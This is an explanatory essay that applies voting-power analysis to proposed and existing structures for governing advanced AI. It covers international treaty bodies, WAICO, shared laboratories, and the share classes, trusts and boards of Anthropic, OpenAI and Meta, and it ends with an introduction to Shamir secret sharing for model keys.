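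The voting record supports this fear. In December 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission, which consisted of the Security Council's members and Canada, approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

Baruch had a good argument too, since a great power that could veto its own punishment could break an agreement with impunity. But majority voting probably would not have solved this problem, because punishing a great power could well have meant war, and no voting rule would have made other countries willing to fight. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reproduces a summary of the proposals in which a grave violation might also create a right of self-defence.

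The veto was not the only obstacle. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, which only the United States had at the time, as the American diplomat Smith reported from Moscow in June. According to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Soviet leaders did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. A compromise on the veto might therefore not have led to an agreement.

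### A treaty with two vetoes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop development of AI that far exceeds human abilities, has drafted a treaty that keeps the great powers' vetoes. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an Executive Council would oversee a technical body that monitors chips and AI research. The council would need consensus for all "proactive" decisions.

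The draft deliberately leaves open which countries would sit on the council, but in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) it starts with only the United States and China. Each would then have a veto and half of the power on either index. The other signatories would be dummies with no vote, though the council could invite some of them to its discussions.

A larger council would give more members a veto, which would make it harder for the council to act. If members voted at random, a council of two would approve one proposal in four, and a council of five one in 32. Each member's power to prevent action is 100% in both cases, but its power to initiate action falls from 33% to 3%.

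To avoid paralysis, the technical body could make decisions on its own, which would stand unless a council member vetoed them. A single member could therefore stop either body's decisions, but doing nothing would stop only the council's. This difference matters if a government is divided or distracted, or would be embarrassed to object openly.

The technical body's Director-General could also make emergency changes to key thresholds, such as the computing power a training run may use, for up to 30 days without the council's approval. It is unclear whether a member could veto such a change during that time. If so, the Director-General would only set the default. Otherwise, the Director-General would be a dictator over those limits for a month, and could perhaps extend this by issuing a new emergency change. The council can recall the Director-General, but if recall also requires consensus,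 either the United States or China could keep a Director-General in office against the other's wishes.

The hardest case, and the one that worried Baruch, is a country using its veto to protect itself. MIRI's summary lists approving challenge inspections (those prompted by a suspicion of cheating) among the council's functions, and says that the council acts unanimously. Read literally, this allows China or the United States to veto an inspection of its own facilities. Excluding the suspected country from the vote would fix this, but would risk repeating the deadlock of 1946.

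The case for this design is that neither great power would join without a veto, and that a treaty missing either one would be useless. The draft also centralises only a few functions, so a veto can obstruct less. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), who wrote the draft, concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Of the bodies in this section designed for AI, only the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has a signed treaty. China initiated it, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The United States is not a member. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify the agreement. Three days later, the Chinese foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO had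 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

Each member has one vote on the organization's council. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the council can meet only if two thirds of the members attend, and it has to seek consensus. If it can't reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal needs the votes of two thirds of the members present and voting.

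The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so the council could start work with very few members.

| Members | Needed for a meeting | Votes needed at the smallest possible meeting | Votes needed if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

These figures assume that every member present votes yes or no. Magliveras gives lower figures of 13 votes with 29 members and one vote with three. But 13 is only 65% of 20, and one is only half of two. One vote would be enough if the other member at the meeting abstained, because "present and voting" normally excludes members who abstain. So in a body of three, two countries could probably adopt the rules of procedure and the scale of contributions before most of the founding members had ratified.

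No member has a veto in the fallback vote. With 38 members, China has 2.6% of the power on either index, the same as Lesotho. Any 13 members can block a proposal by voting against it when everyone attends. They can also block it by not attending, because the remaining 25 are one short of a quorum.

In August 2026, WAICO had 13 members in Africa, 16 in Asia (counting Russia), five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe, according to a list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. If each region voted as a bloc, the body would be [25; 16, 13, 5, 3]. Asia and Africa could pass anything together, and nothing could pass without both of them, so the Latin American and European members would be dummies. Regions seldom vote this uniformly, but the example shows that the 13 African governments could gain a veto by coordinating,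 and China's single vote could not override it.

The figures above apply if the chair or a simple majority can decide that every effort to reach consensus has been exhausted. If any member can insist on further talks, a country that wants to preserve the status quo can delay the vote indefinitely, so every member has a veto in practice. WAICO's rules of procedure could settle this either way.

The main argument for WAICO is legitimacy. At its launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and China's president, Xi Jinping, presented the organization as an answer to the call of the Global South. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) argues that equal votes give developing countries leverage and keep technologically advanced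 countries from dominating.

But equal votes don't give members equal influence over AI. WAICO's mandate covers only civilian uses, and it mostly shares skills, matches suppliers with users and coordinates standards. It does not control any powerful AI system. Magliveras thinks it could still issue legally binding principles. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities and leaves open whether they will shape the standards or just adopt Chinese-led ones. As the host country, China could also strongly influence the council's agenda.

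### A shared laboratory

Some proposals would have countries build AI together in a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. The name does not specify a voting rule. At CERN, contributions depend on national income, but the council generally decides by a majority of member states. A country that pays a large part of the budget has the same vote as one that pays very little.

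ITER, an international project to develop fusion power, is probably a closer model for a laboratory that includes rival great powers. Its members are the EU, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. Forethought reports that ITER weights votes by contribution, and that the EU has about 45% of the vote and each other member about 10%. But many decisions require unanimity, including those on the budget, the choice of Director-General and the admission of members.

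Suppose an AI laboratory had seven members, one with 45% of the votes and six sharing the rest equally. It could choose among several rules.

| Rule | Banzhaf index, largest funder | Banzhaf index, each other member | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, majority | 14.3% | 14.3% | 50% |
| Weighted votes, majority | 83.8% | 2.7% | 50% |
| Weighted votes, two thirds | 41.2% | 9.8% | 32.8% |
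| Unanimity | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |

Under a weighted majority, the largest funder needs only one partner to pass a measure, and the other six members can pass one without it only if they all agree. Its vote therefore decides the outcome in 62 of the 64 ways the others can vote, while each other member's vote is decisive in only two. A two-thirds threshold brings each member's power much closer to its share of contributions. The largest funder then needs three partners, although it gains a veto because the others have only 55% of the votes.

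Majority voting makes it easier to act quickly, while weighting votes helps to attract large funders. Unanimity reassures countries that fear being exploited, but if members voted at random, almost nothing would pass. ITER combines weighted votes with unanimity on the most sensitive questions, including the budget, so the EU's 45% share gives it no more formal power over the budget than India has.

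### Open Global Investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Open Global Investment model (2025) would leave AGI in the hands of private companies but let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host government would regulate these companies, perhaps much more strictly than others. Bostrom sees this as a kind of dual veto, because a project would need the support of both the company and the host government, whereas a government-run project would need only the government's.

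This is a compound game, and the model does not specify the company's internal voting rule. If three groups of shareholders have equal votes and any two can decide for the company, the host government has a swing whenever the company is in favour, which is half the time. A group of shareholders has a swing only when the government approves and the other two groups disagree with each other, which is a quarter of the time. The Banzhaf index is therefore 40% for the government and 20% for each group.

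If the government also bought one group's shares, it would need the support of only one of the remaining two. Power would then be divided as in [51; 50, 49, 1], with 60% for the government and 20% for each of the others. Foreign investors would be dummies if a single shareholder held more than half the votes, however many countries owned the remaining shares.

Bostrom's dual veto also assumes that the host government respects the company's right to refuse. If the government can order the company to build or release a model, neither the company nor its foreign shareholders have a veto. Those shareholders would rely on property law and the courts, which protect them only as far as the host government is willing to comply.

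Supporters point out that this model doesn't need massive public funding and would probably be acceptable to the companies, their staff and their investors. It could also be set up faster than a new international organisation. Critics object that it would legitimise enormous profits for founders and early investors who they believe made AI more dangerous. Wide ownership may spread those profits more fairly, but it doesn't necessarily give more people control.

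### Equal seats for four groups

Several proposals would also give votes to parties other than states. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* suggests equal representation for states, industry, researchers and civil society, but does not specify the number of seats or the voting threshold. If each group had five seats, the body could decide by a majority of all 20 members or by chamber voting, in which a proposal needs a majority within every group.

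| | Majority of all 20 | Majority in every group |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest votes that can pass a proposal | 11 | 12 |
| Fewest members who can block one | 10 | 3 |
| Power to act | 41.2% | 6.3% |
| Industry's power to prevent, if united | 87.0% | 100% |
| Industry's power to initiate, if united | 72.4% | 6.7% |

Under chamber voting, a proposal can fail with 17 votes in favour if the three members against it all belong to the same group, even though the thresholds of 11 and 12 are close. Both rules give every member an equal share of power, but they produce different results when a group votes as a bloc. The last two rows assume that industry votes as a bloc and the other 15 members vote independently.

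Under the overall majority rule, a united industry group is very effective at getting proposals passed, because its five votes often tip a divided body. Chamber voting lets industry block any proposal, but industry can rarely get one passed because it still needs majorities in three other groups. The better rule for civil society depends on what it wants. Chamber voting would protect it from being outvoted but would also let three company representatives block a safety rule that everyone else supported.

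The contrast is sharper when groups form alliances. Many AI researchers work for AI companies or depend on their money. If researchers and industry always voted together, they would have 10 of the 20 votes. If states and civil society each voted as a bloc, the body would be [11; 10, 5, 5], giving the alliance a veto and 60% of the power on the Banzhaf index. Under chamber voting, states and civil society would keep their own vetoes, and the alliance, states and civil society would each have a third of the power.

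Bayer recognises that one group could capture the organisation, and would give states a veto over foundational standards but not over technical enforcement. Enforcement would mostly consist of cutting off online access to powerful models. This resembles Baruch's principle, because countries would consent to the rules but couldn't individually block their enforcement against themselves. Enforcement might work better than it would have in 1946, because revoking an access key is far easier than punishing a great power. But it would do little against a state that runs its own models on its own computers, and Bayer acknowledges that closed systems could bypass this kind of control.

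The veto over standards has two plausible meanings. If it belongs to states as a group, a standard needs three of the five state votes as well as 11 votes overall, and about 29% of proposals would pass if members voted at random. If each state has its own veto, all five must agree, and fewer than 3% would pass. The second reading would also create a large difference in influence between states with a seat and those without one.

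Bayer supports the mixed membership because, she argues, states provide authority, companies provide technical infrastructure, and researchers and civil society provide expertise and public accountability. She also proposes a rapid-response body that could convene within hours. *Should AI Be Organized?* instead argues for a body run by states, with an advisory council in which affected communities, developers and member states have equal voices. Its model is the International Labour Organization (ILO), where each country sends two government delegates, one employer and one worker. If the ILO's three groups voted as blocs, governments would have a veto and three swings, while employers and workers would have one swing each. Equal voices would remove the governments' advantage, but an advisory council has no votes on the final decision, so all its members would be dummies in the formal sense.

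The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining in international waters, already uses chambers. Important decisions by its 36-member council need a two-thirds majority, and a majority in any one chamber can block them. Some chambers have only four members, so three countries can stop a proposal that the other 33 support. The authority was meant to prevent conflict before deep-sea mining became possible, but the United States never joined. Forethought tentatively attributes this to the lack of weighted voting. If that is right, a veto for groups of states was not a good enough substitute for weighting each state's vote.

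### Support and objection at ICANN

One of Bayer's models is ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. ICANN's board makes most decisions, but under bylaws adopted in 2016 a body called the Empowered Community can overrule it on some matters and remove its directors. The Empowered Community has five participants, each with one voice. They represent the registries for internet addresses, the managers of country domains such as .uk, the groups concerned with generic domains such as .com, individual internet users, and governments.

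Each participant can support a proposal, object to it or abstain. Changing the most important bylaws requires at least three supporters and no more than one objector. Rejecting a budget or removing the whole board requires at least four supporters and no more than one objector.

The limit on objections to a bylaw change decides the outcome when three participants support the change and the other two object. It has no effect with four supporters, because only one participant is left to object. If nobody abstained, the rules for changing bylaws and removing the board would be identical, because a vote of three to two would fail under both. With abstentions allowed, two reluctant participants can stop the removal of the board by withholding their support, but they must both object openly to stop a bylaw change.

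If each participant were equally likely to support, object or abstain, 41 of the 243 possible combinations (17%) would meet the lower requirement and 11 (5%) would meet the higher one. No participant has a veto under either rule, so governments need at least one ally to block anything.

ICANN's bylaws also limit governments when they have a direct stake in the outcome. If the board acts on the governments' formal advice and the community wants to challenge it, governments cannot take part, and a challenge that would otherwise need four supporters needs only three. Baruch wanted a similar limit on countries accused of violating the atomic treaty, though those countries had much more to lose than the participants at ICANN.

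A body with Bayer's four groups could borrow this system and require three groups in favour, so that no single group could block a decision. Five of the 16 possible combinations of yes and no votes would then pass, compared with one if all four groups had to agree. However, three groups could overrule the fourth, even if it were states or civil society. States might accept this for technical standards, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting it for decisions about their own most powerful AI systems.

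## Who controls AI companies through shares, trusts and boards

AI companies already divide control under rules that are in force, whereas most of the international bodies described so far are only proposals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has unusually complicated rules. It became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026, and its founders, trustees, directors, employees and investors all hold different formal powers. OpenAI gives comparable control to a foundation, and Meta gives it to one founder.

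The prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the directors | None |
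| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

### One share with a majority of the votes

Classes A and F vote together on general matters, including shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Class F alone can pass or stop any matter that needs more than half the votes. It is therefore a dictator, and every holder of Class A shares is a dummy, however many shares they own. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the prospectus's warning to investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. If a matter needed two thirds of the votes, the founders could still block it alone, but they would need about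 a third of the Class A votes to pass it.

The arrangement required existing investors to give up influence by making their votes ineffective. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its shareholders to approve the arrangement.

The founders' control does not depend on how much of the company they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, for a total of 1.68 billion. Lichtenberg gives another block of 846.8 million shares as about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in total and a combined founder stake of near 10%. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company, but Class F would still carry 50.1% of the votes.

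Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has a more familiar kind of control. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* names him among the founders who hold shares with extra votes. At Meta, these shares carry ten votes each. If one person held all the ten-vote shares in such a company and everyone else held one-vote shares, that person would need just over one eleventh of all shares for a majority of the votes. A founder who sold below that level would lose control, whereas Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without reducing Class F's 50.1%.

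Zuckerberg has a majority of Meta's votes, which makes him a dictator in shareholder votes. At Anthropic, four of the seven founders must agree on how to use the Class F share. The seven are Dario Amodei (chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (president and board chair), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A founder has a swing, meaning their vote decides the outcome, when the other six split evenly. Those six can vote in 64 ways, and 20 of these are 3–3 splits, so each founder's Penrose-Banzhaf measure is 20/64, or 31.25%.

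If the Amodeis always voted together, the founders' company would become [4; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. The pair would decide the outcome 62.5% of the time, and each of the other five founders 25% of the time. These figures assume that the pair and the other founders vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no. But the founders have worked together since they left OpenAI in 2020, and Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, describes them as a united group. 3–3 splits may therefore be rare. If so, the founders usually win together, and a single founder's vote rarely decides the outcome.

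Public shareholders gain influence only if the founders can't reach a majority. Class F's votes then divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A proposal that wins 60% of the Class A votes would also win 60% of Class F's, so the Class A majority decides.

Seven founders who all vote yes or no cannot tie, so a deadlock would require an abstention, a vacancy or a choice among three or more candidates. With six founders, the probability of a 3–3 tie is 20/64, the same as the probability that a given founder has the swing vote when there are seven. Class A's majority breaks the tie, so Class A as a whole then acts exactly like a seventh founder.

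| Founders remaining | Chance that Class A decides | Each founder's chance of deciding |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 31.25% |
| 6 | 31.25% | 31.25% |
| 5 | 0 | 37.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% |

Public shareholders would therefore gain some influence if one founder left and lose it again if another did. A founder can lose their place by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". The table assumes that nobody replaces a departing founder, although Reuters mentions successors. Class F lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

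Public holders would share the deciding vote with the founders, who also vote their own Class A shares, at least a tenth of the class. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The proxies make no difference while four founders agree, but they could give Amodei's side an advantage in an even split.

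Amazon and Google have a large financial stake in Anthropic but no ordinary votes. They are dummies even if the founders deadlock, unless they sell their Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, who would receive voting Class A shares. But they supply Anthropic with computing power and finance. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. That may matter more to management than a few per cent of the votes would.

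### From trustees to directors

The board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four directors and can remove them, and Class F normally determines who fills the other three. This makes the structure a compound game, a body whose members are chosen or directed by voting groups.

If the trust has its full five members and decides by simple majority, a trustee decides the outcome when the other four split 2–2, which happens in 6 of 16 cases, or 37.5%. The trustee's influence over the company also depends on whether the directors do what the trust wants. If one director follows the trust and the other six vote by coin toss, that director decides the outcome 31.25% of the time. The trustee's chance of deciding a board vote is then 37.5% × 31.25%, or 11.7%.

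| Directors who follow the trust | Chance that they decide a board vote | A trustee's chance of deciding it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 31.25% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 23.4% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 32.8% |
| 4 | 100% | 37.5% |

In the last row, the trust's four directors can pass anything that needs a simple majority, and the other three are dummies. The founders' 50.1% of the shareholder votes does not help them in board votes.

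The opposite case, in which the founders' three directors vote as a bloc and the trust's four vote independently, is at least as plausible. The board then becomes [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1]. The founders' bloc needs only one other director to win and decides the outcome 87.5% of the time, while each of the trust's directors does so 12.5% of the time. Each founder would then have a 27.3% chance of deciding a board vote (31.25% × 87.5%). A trust could therefore have much less influence than a united minority, even if it can appoint most of the board.

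Under the prospectus, the trust's directors are unlikely to simply take instructions from the trustees. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over strategy or day-to-day management. The directors must also weigh shareholders' interests against the company's public benefit purpose. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) says the trust can stop company decisions. Both descriptions can be right if the trust acts through its directors, because it can replace a director who ignores a serious concern. But replacing directors takes time, and the trustees have to learn of the problem first.

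*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the charter in force before the flotation required Anthropic to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. This notice would give the trust a chance to ask its directors to intervene, but would not give the trustees a vote on the transfer.

Empty seats can change this balance a lot. In October 2026, four of the trust's five seats were filled. If a decision needs three votes, having four trustees instead of five leaves each trustee's chance of casting the deciding vote at 37.5%, but lowers the chance that a proposal passes from 50% to 31.25%. In Coleman's terms, each trustee's power to prevent action rises from 37.5% to 60%, and the power to initiate it falls from 37.5% to 27.3%. An empty seat therefore makes it harder for the trust to act, including to dismiss a director.

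The board has had a more serious vacancy, which ended the trust's majority. The trust had gained that majority on 14 April 2026, when Anthropic announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Another of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned on 22 May. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted that this left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. The seat was still empty in early October.

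The charter at the time gave the chief executive an extra vote to break ties. A six-member board with this rule is equivalent to [4; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], so Dario Amodei's chance of deciding an outcome rose from 31.25% with a full board to 62.5%. Because the trust had left its own seat vacant, the directors elected by stockholders would have won every ordinary vote if the two sides had opposed each other.

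The chief executive could not use the extra vote when he had a conflict of interest, as he would in a vote on his own dismissal. But a 3–3 tie would still have kept him in office, because dismissing him required a majority.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board. This exempts Anthropic from the rule that its nominating committee must be independent, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. A separate safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both probably owe their seats to the trust, although loops had to infer this for Liddell by elimination.

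When Class F lapses, the board will split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Public shareholders would then control the seats the founders now fill, but they probably could not replace all of those directors at one annual meeting. The trust would keep its majority, and the transition would not make it accountable to the public.

### Who can overrule the trust

The security of the trust's formal power depends on the rules for removing it, and the original design gave stockholders a way to do so. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described a supermajority of stockholders as a "failsafe" against the trustees. The required supermajority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful.

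*Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on LessWrong, gives the figures from an earlier charter. Changing the trust's powers through the charter required the approval of at least 75% of the board, plus either the support of each stockholder group listed in the first three rows or a very large majority of all votes.

| Support needed from | Before November 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
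| Founders' voting stock | A majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | A majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | A majority | 75% |
| Or: all voting stock together | 75% | 85% |

The board's consent was a strong protection once the trust had its majority. On a full board of seven, 75% means six directors, so a change would have needed at least three of the trust's four, and any two of them could block it. With one of the trust's seats empty, the requirement fell to five of six directors, and a change would have needed only two of the trust's three.

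The charter's meaning was still uncertain. The same post's author noted that other clauses seemed to let the trust's special stock exist until the trust chose to convert it, and to forbid the company from disempowering the trust in the meantime. On that reading, the supermajorities could achieve nothing without the trust's consent. The author said this interpretation "seems crazy" and suspected a misunderstanding.

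In October 2026, loops read the charter as amended the previous month and found no way for shareholders to override the trust. Converting its Class T share into ordinary stock required both the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in the separate trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes instead from the later filing that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. The two accounts may be compatible, because loops examined the pre-IPO charter and expected the company to amend it again. The new Class E stock fits Mowshowitz's reading, because it gives employees votes on specified protections and little else.

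On balance, the evidence suggests that the founders can overrule the trust if enough employees support them. Mowshowitz's list of conclusions omits the size of the majorities required. They depend on the new charter, the trust agreement and the founders' agreement, all of which Rijo lists among the documents Anthropic filed with the prospectus. Requiring a simple majority of employees would protect the trust much less than requiring, say, 85%.

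If both groups must consent, each has a veto over an override. Suppose an override needs four founders and a majority of the employees' votes, and that employees as a bloc are equally likely to support or oppose it. Each founder would then have a swing with probability 31.25% × 50%, or 15.6%, and the trustees and public shareholders would be dummies. But employees work for the company the founders run, so their votes are not independent of the founders' votes. They also lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, so anyone who does so in protest loses the right to vote on the dispute.

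The new structure would also change who can threaten the trust. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a paper that considered Anthropic's arrangement a better model than OpenAI's. The key difference was that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. Outside investors now have at most 49.9% of the general votes, so they could not reach any supermajority of those votes without Class F. If the old 85% route had survived, the founders would have needed about 70% of the Class A votes as well as their own. An override by founders and employees would not require investors' approval.

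This power may affect the trustees even if nobody uses it. Before appointing directors who might dismiss the chief executive, they would have to consider whether the founders and staff would respond by removing the trust's authority.

### OpenAI's foundation and November 2023

OpenAI's commercial business is also a public benefit corporation. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls it but holds only 26% of the equity. If the foundation were an ordinary shareholder with 26% of the votes, the other holders could outvote it by uniting. But *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a memorandum with California's attorney general confirms the foundation's right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. In voting-power terms, the foundation is therefore a dictator in the choice of directors, and the owners of the other 74% are dummies.

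This power is broader than that of Anthropic's trust, which chooses four of seven directors. The practical value of the foundation's power depends on whether its board can disagree with the company's. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If the same people form the majority on each, the compound game effectively has only one stage, because directors who approved a decision at the company would have to vote against themselves at the foundation. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, adds that with so many shared directors, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

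OpenAI has separated some of the roles. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher appointed in September 2026, is a director of the foundation and attends the commercial board's meetings as an observer without a vote. Christiano is formally a dummy on the commercial board, but he hears the company's plans and can report them to the foundation's board, which appoints all the commercial board's directors.

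OpenAI's history is a reason to doubt powers of this kind. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Altman was also a director, and the sixth director, Greg Brockman, who was the company's president, resigned the same day. The four had followed a rule that let a majority of the board remove the chief executive, and nobody else had a vote.

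Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four remaining directors, signed the employees' letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The other three were still a majority of the board. They could have refused to reinstate Altman, and no shareholder could have outvoted them.

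Four days after the dismissal, Altman was chief executive again. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board. On paper, the employees and investors had been dummies, but without their labor and money the board would have governed an almost empty company. Their refusal to cooperate worked as a veto over the dismissal, though no charter gave them one.

How far this case applies to other boards is debatable, and the reasons for the dismissal remain contested. An independent review concluded that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, caused it. The directors gave staff very little explanation, and a board with better evidence and an agreed successor might have held out. Still, the crisis shows that to dismiss a popular chief executive, a board needs both the votes and enough staff willing to work for the successor.

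If the directors of Anthropic's trust dismissed Dario Amodei, they could face an employee revolt like the one at OpenAI. If Mowshowitz is right about the override, Anthropic's employees could also join the founders in a lawful vote to remove the trust's powers, an option OpenAI's staff lacked. This could be seen as an advantage, because a formal vote would show how many employees really supported the founders, whereas a public letter can put pressure on people to sign.

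### Why companies insulate control, and what critics reply

In its prospectus, Anthropic justifies the founders' share by saying that its seven holders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Investors who wanted quick returns might otherwise demand that the company release a risky model or spend less on safety. The prospectus gives examples of commercial restraint, including a decision not to develop image and video generation models. Anthropic also limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities.

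These choices show that Anthropic has sometimes put other goals ahead of sales. Because it made them while it was still private, they are not evidence that it needed special shares to do so. The argument for Class F is that, without it, public investors might prevent similar choices later. The prospectus discloses that the structure could lead to decisions against those investors' financial interests.

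The trust is instead justified by the need for someone to correct founders who become mistaken, greedy or too attached to their own plans, since investors cannot. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes trustees who are insulated from any financial interest in the company and can hold directors to its public purpose at critical moments. OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, has a strong interest in OpenAI's value because it holds a 26% stake.

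Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls Anthropic's structure one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance but also "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character. The founders helped select the first trustees, and trustees now elect their successors for one-year terms. The same voting rules could preserve a shared sense of mission or fill the trust with people who rarely challenge the founders.

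Other critics worry about the trustees' expertise. In October 2026 they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who leads a global health organisation, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the economist Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston similarly noted that the trust seemed to cover foreign policy and economic disruption better than the risk of losing control of AI. A trustee who does not recognise a technical danger is unlikely to use a deciding vote to stop it. But people from outside the field may depend less on its companies and be better able to oversee a large institution.

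Secrecy was a third complaint for years. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the unpublished trust agreement could leave the trustees with no real authority, even if nobody had intended that. As of October 2026, loops still wanted the company to publish the agreement. The filing now includes it, which answers much of this objection because outsiders can check the trustees' powers.

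Founder control without a trust has also had problems. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the issue at annual meetings. Those shareholders could not win a vote because Zuckerberg held a majority. Anthropic spreads the same kind of control over seven people and lets a trust fill most board seats, so a founder with poor judgment would need others' support.

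Supporters of special voting shares can point to financial results. Figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, reported by Lichtenberg, show that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But the shares may not have caused the difference, because founders of the most promising companies are the best placed to demand extra votes. Investor returns are also a poor measure of whether a company handles dangerous technology well.

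Frazier asks who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. He found no explicit statement in Anthropic's prospectus that management must leave this decision to the board. If the chief executive can release a model without a board vote, the trust's four seats can affect the decision only if its directors learn of the plan and call a vote in time.

OpenAI's rules are more explicit. An internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can then halt the release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The chief executive and the committee therefore each have a veto, but the chief executive can block a release just by withholding approval, whereas the committee has to intervene. A committee that is badly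 informed, or unwilling to confront a chief executive who has already survived one dismissal, would let the release go ahead.

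## Splitting keys to AI systems among several holders

A board's vote takes effect only if the people who run the machines obey it. OpenAI's safety committee has formal authority to halt a release, but the company's staff still have the model. If the model is encrypted and several parties each hold part of the key, nobody can open it until enough of them cooperate. This rule is harder to break than a charter, but no court can make an exception for a holder who has lost their part of the key.

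### How secret sharing works

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The person or machine that starts with the secret is called the dealer. The dealer picks a random number, say 5, and draws the line y = 7 + 5x, whose height at x = 0 is the secret. The three holders receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22.

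Here the method counts as if on a clock with 11 hours, numbered 0 to 10, so the three shares become 1, 6 and 0. If the first two holders combine their shares, they see that the line rises by 5 at each step. Going back one step from the first share gives 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 on the clock.

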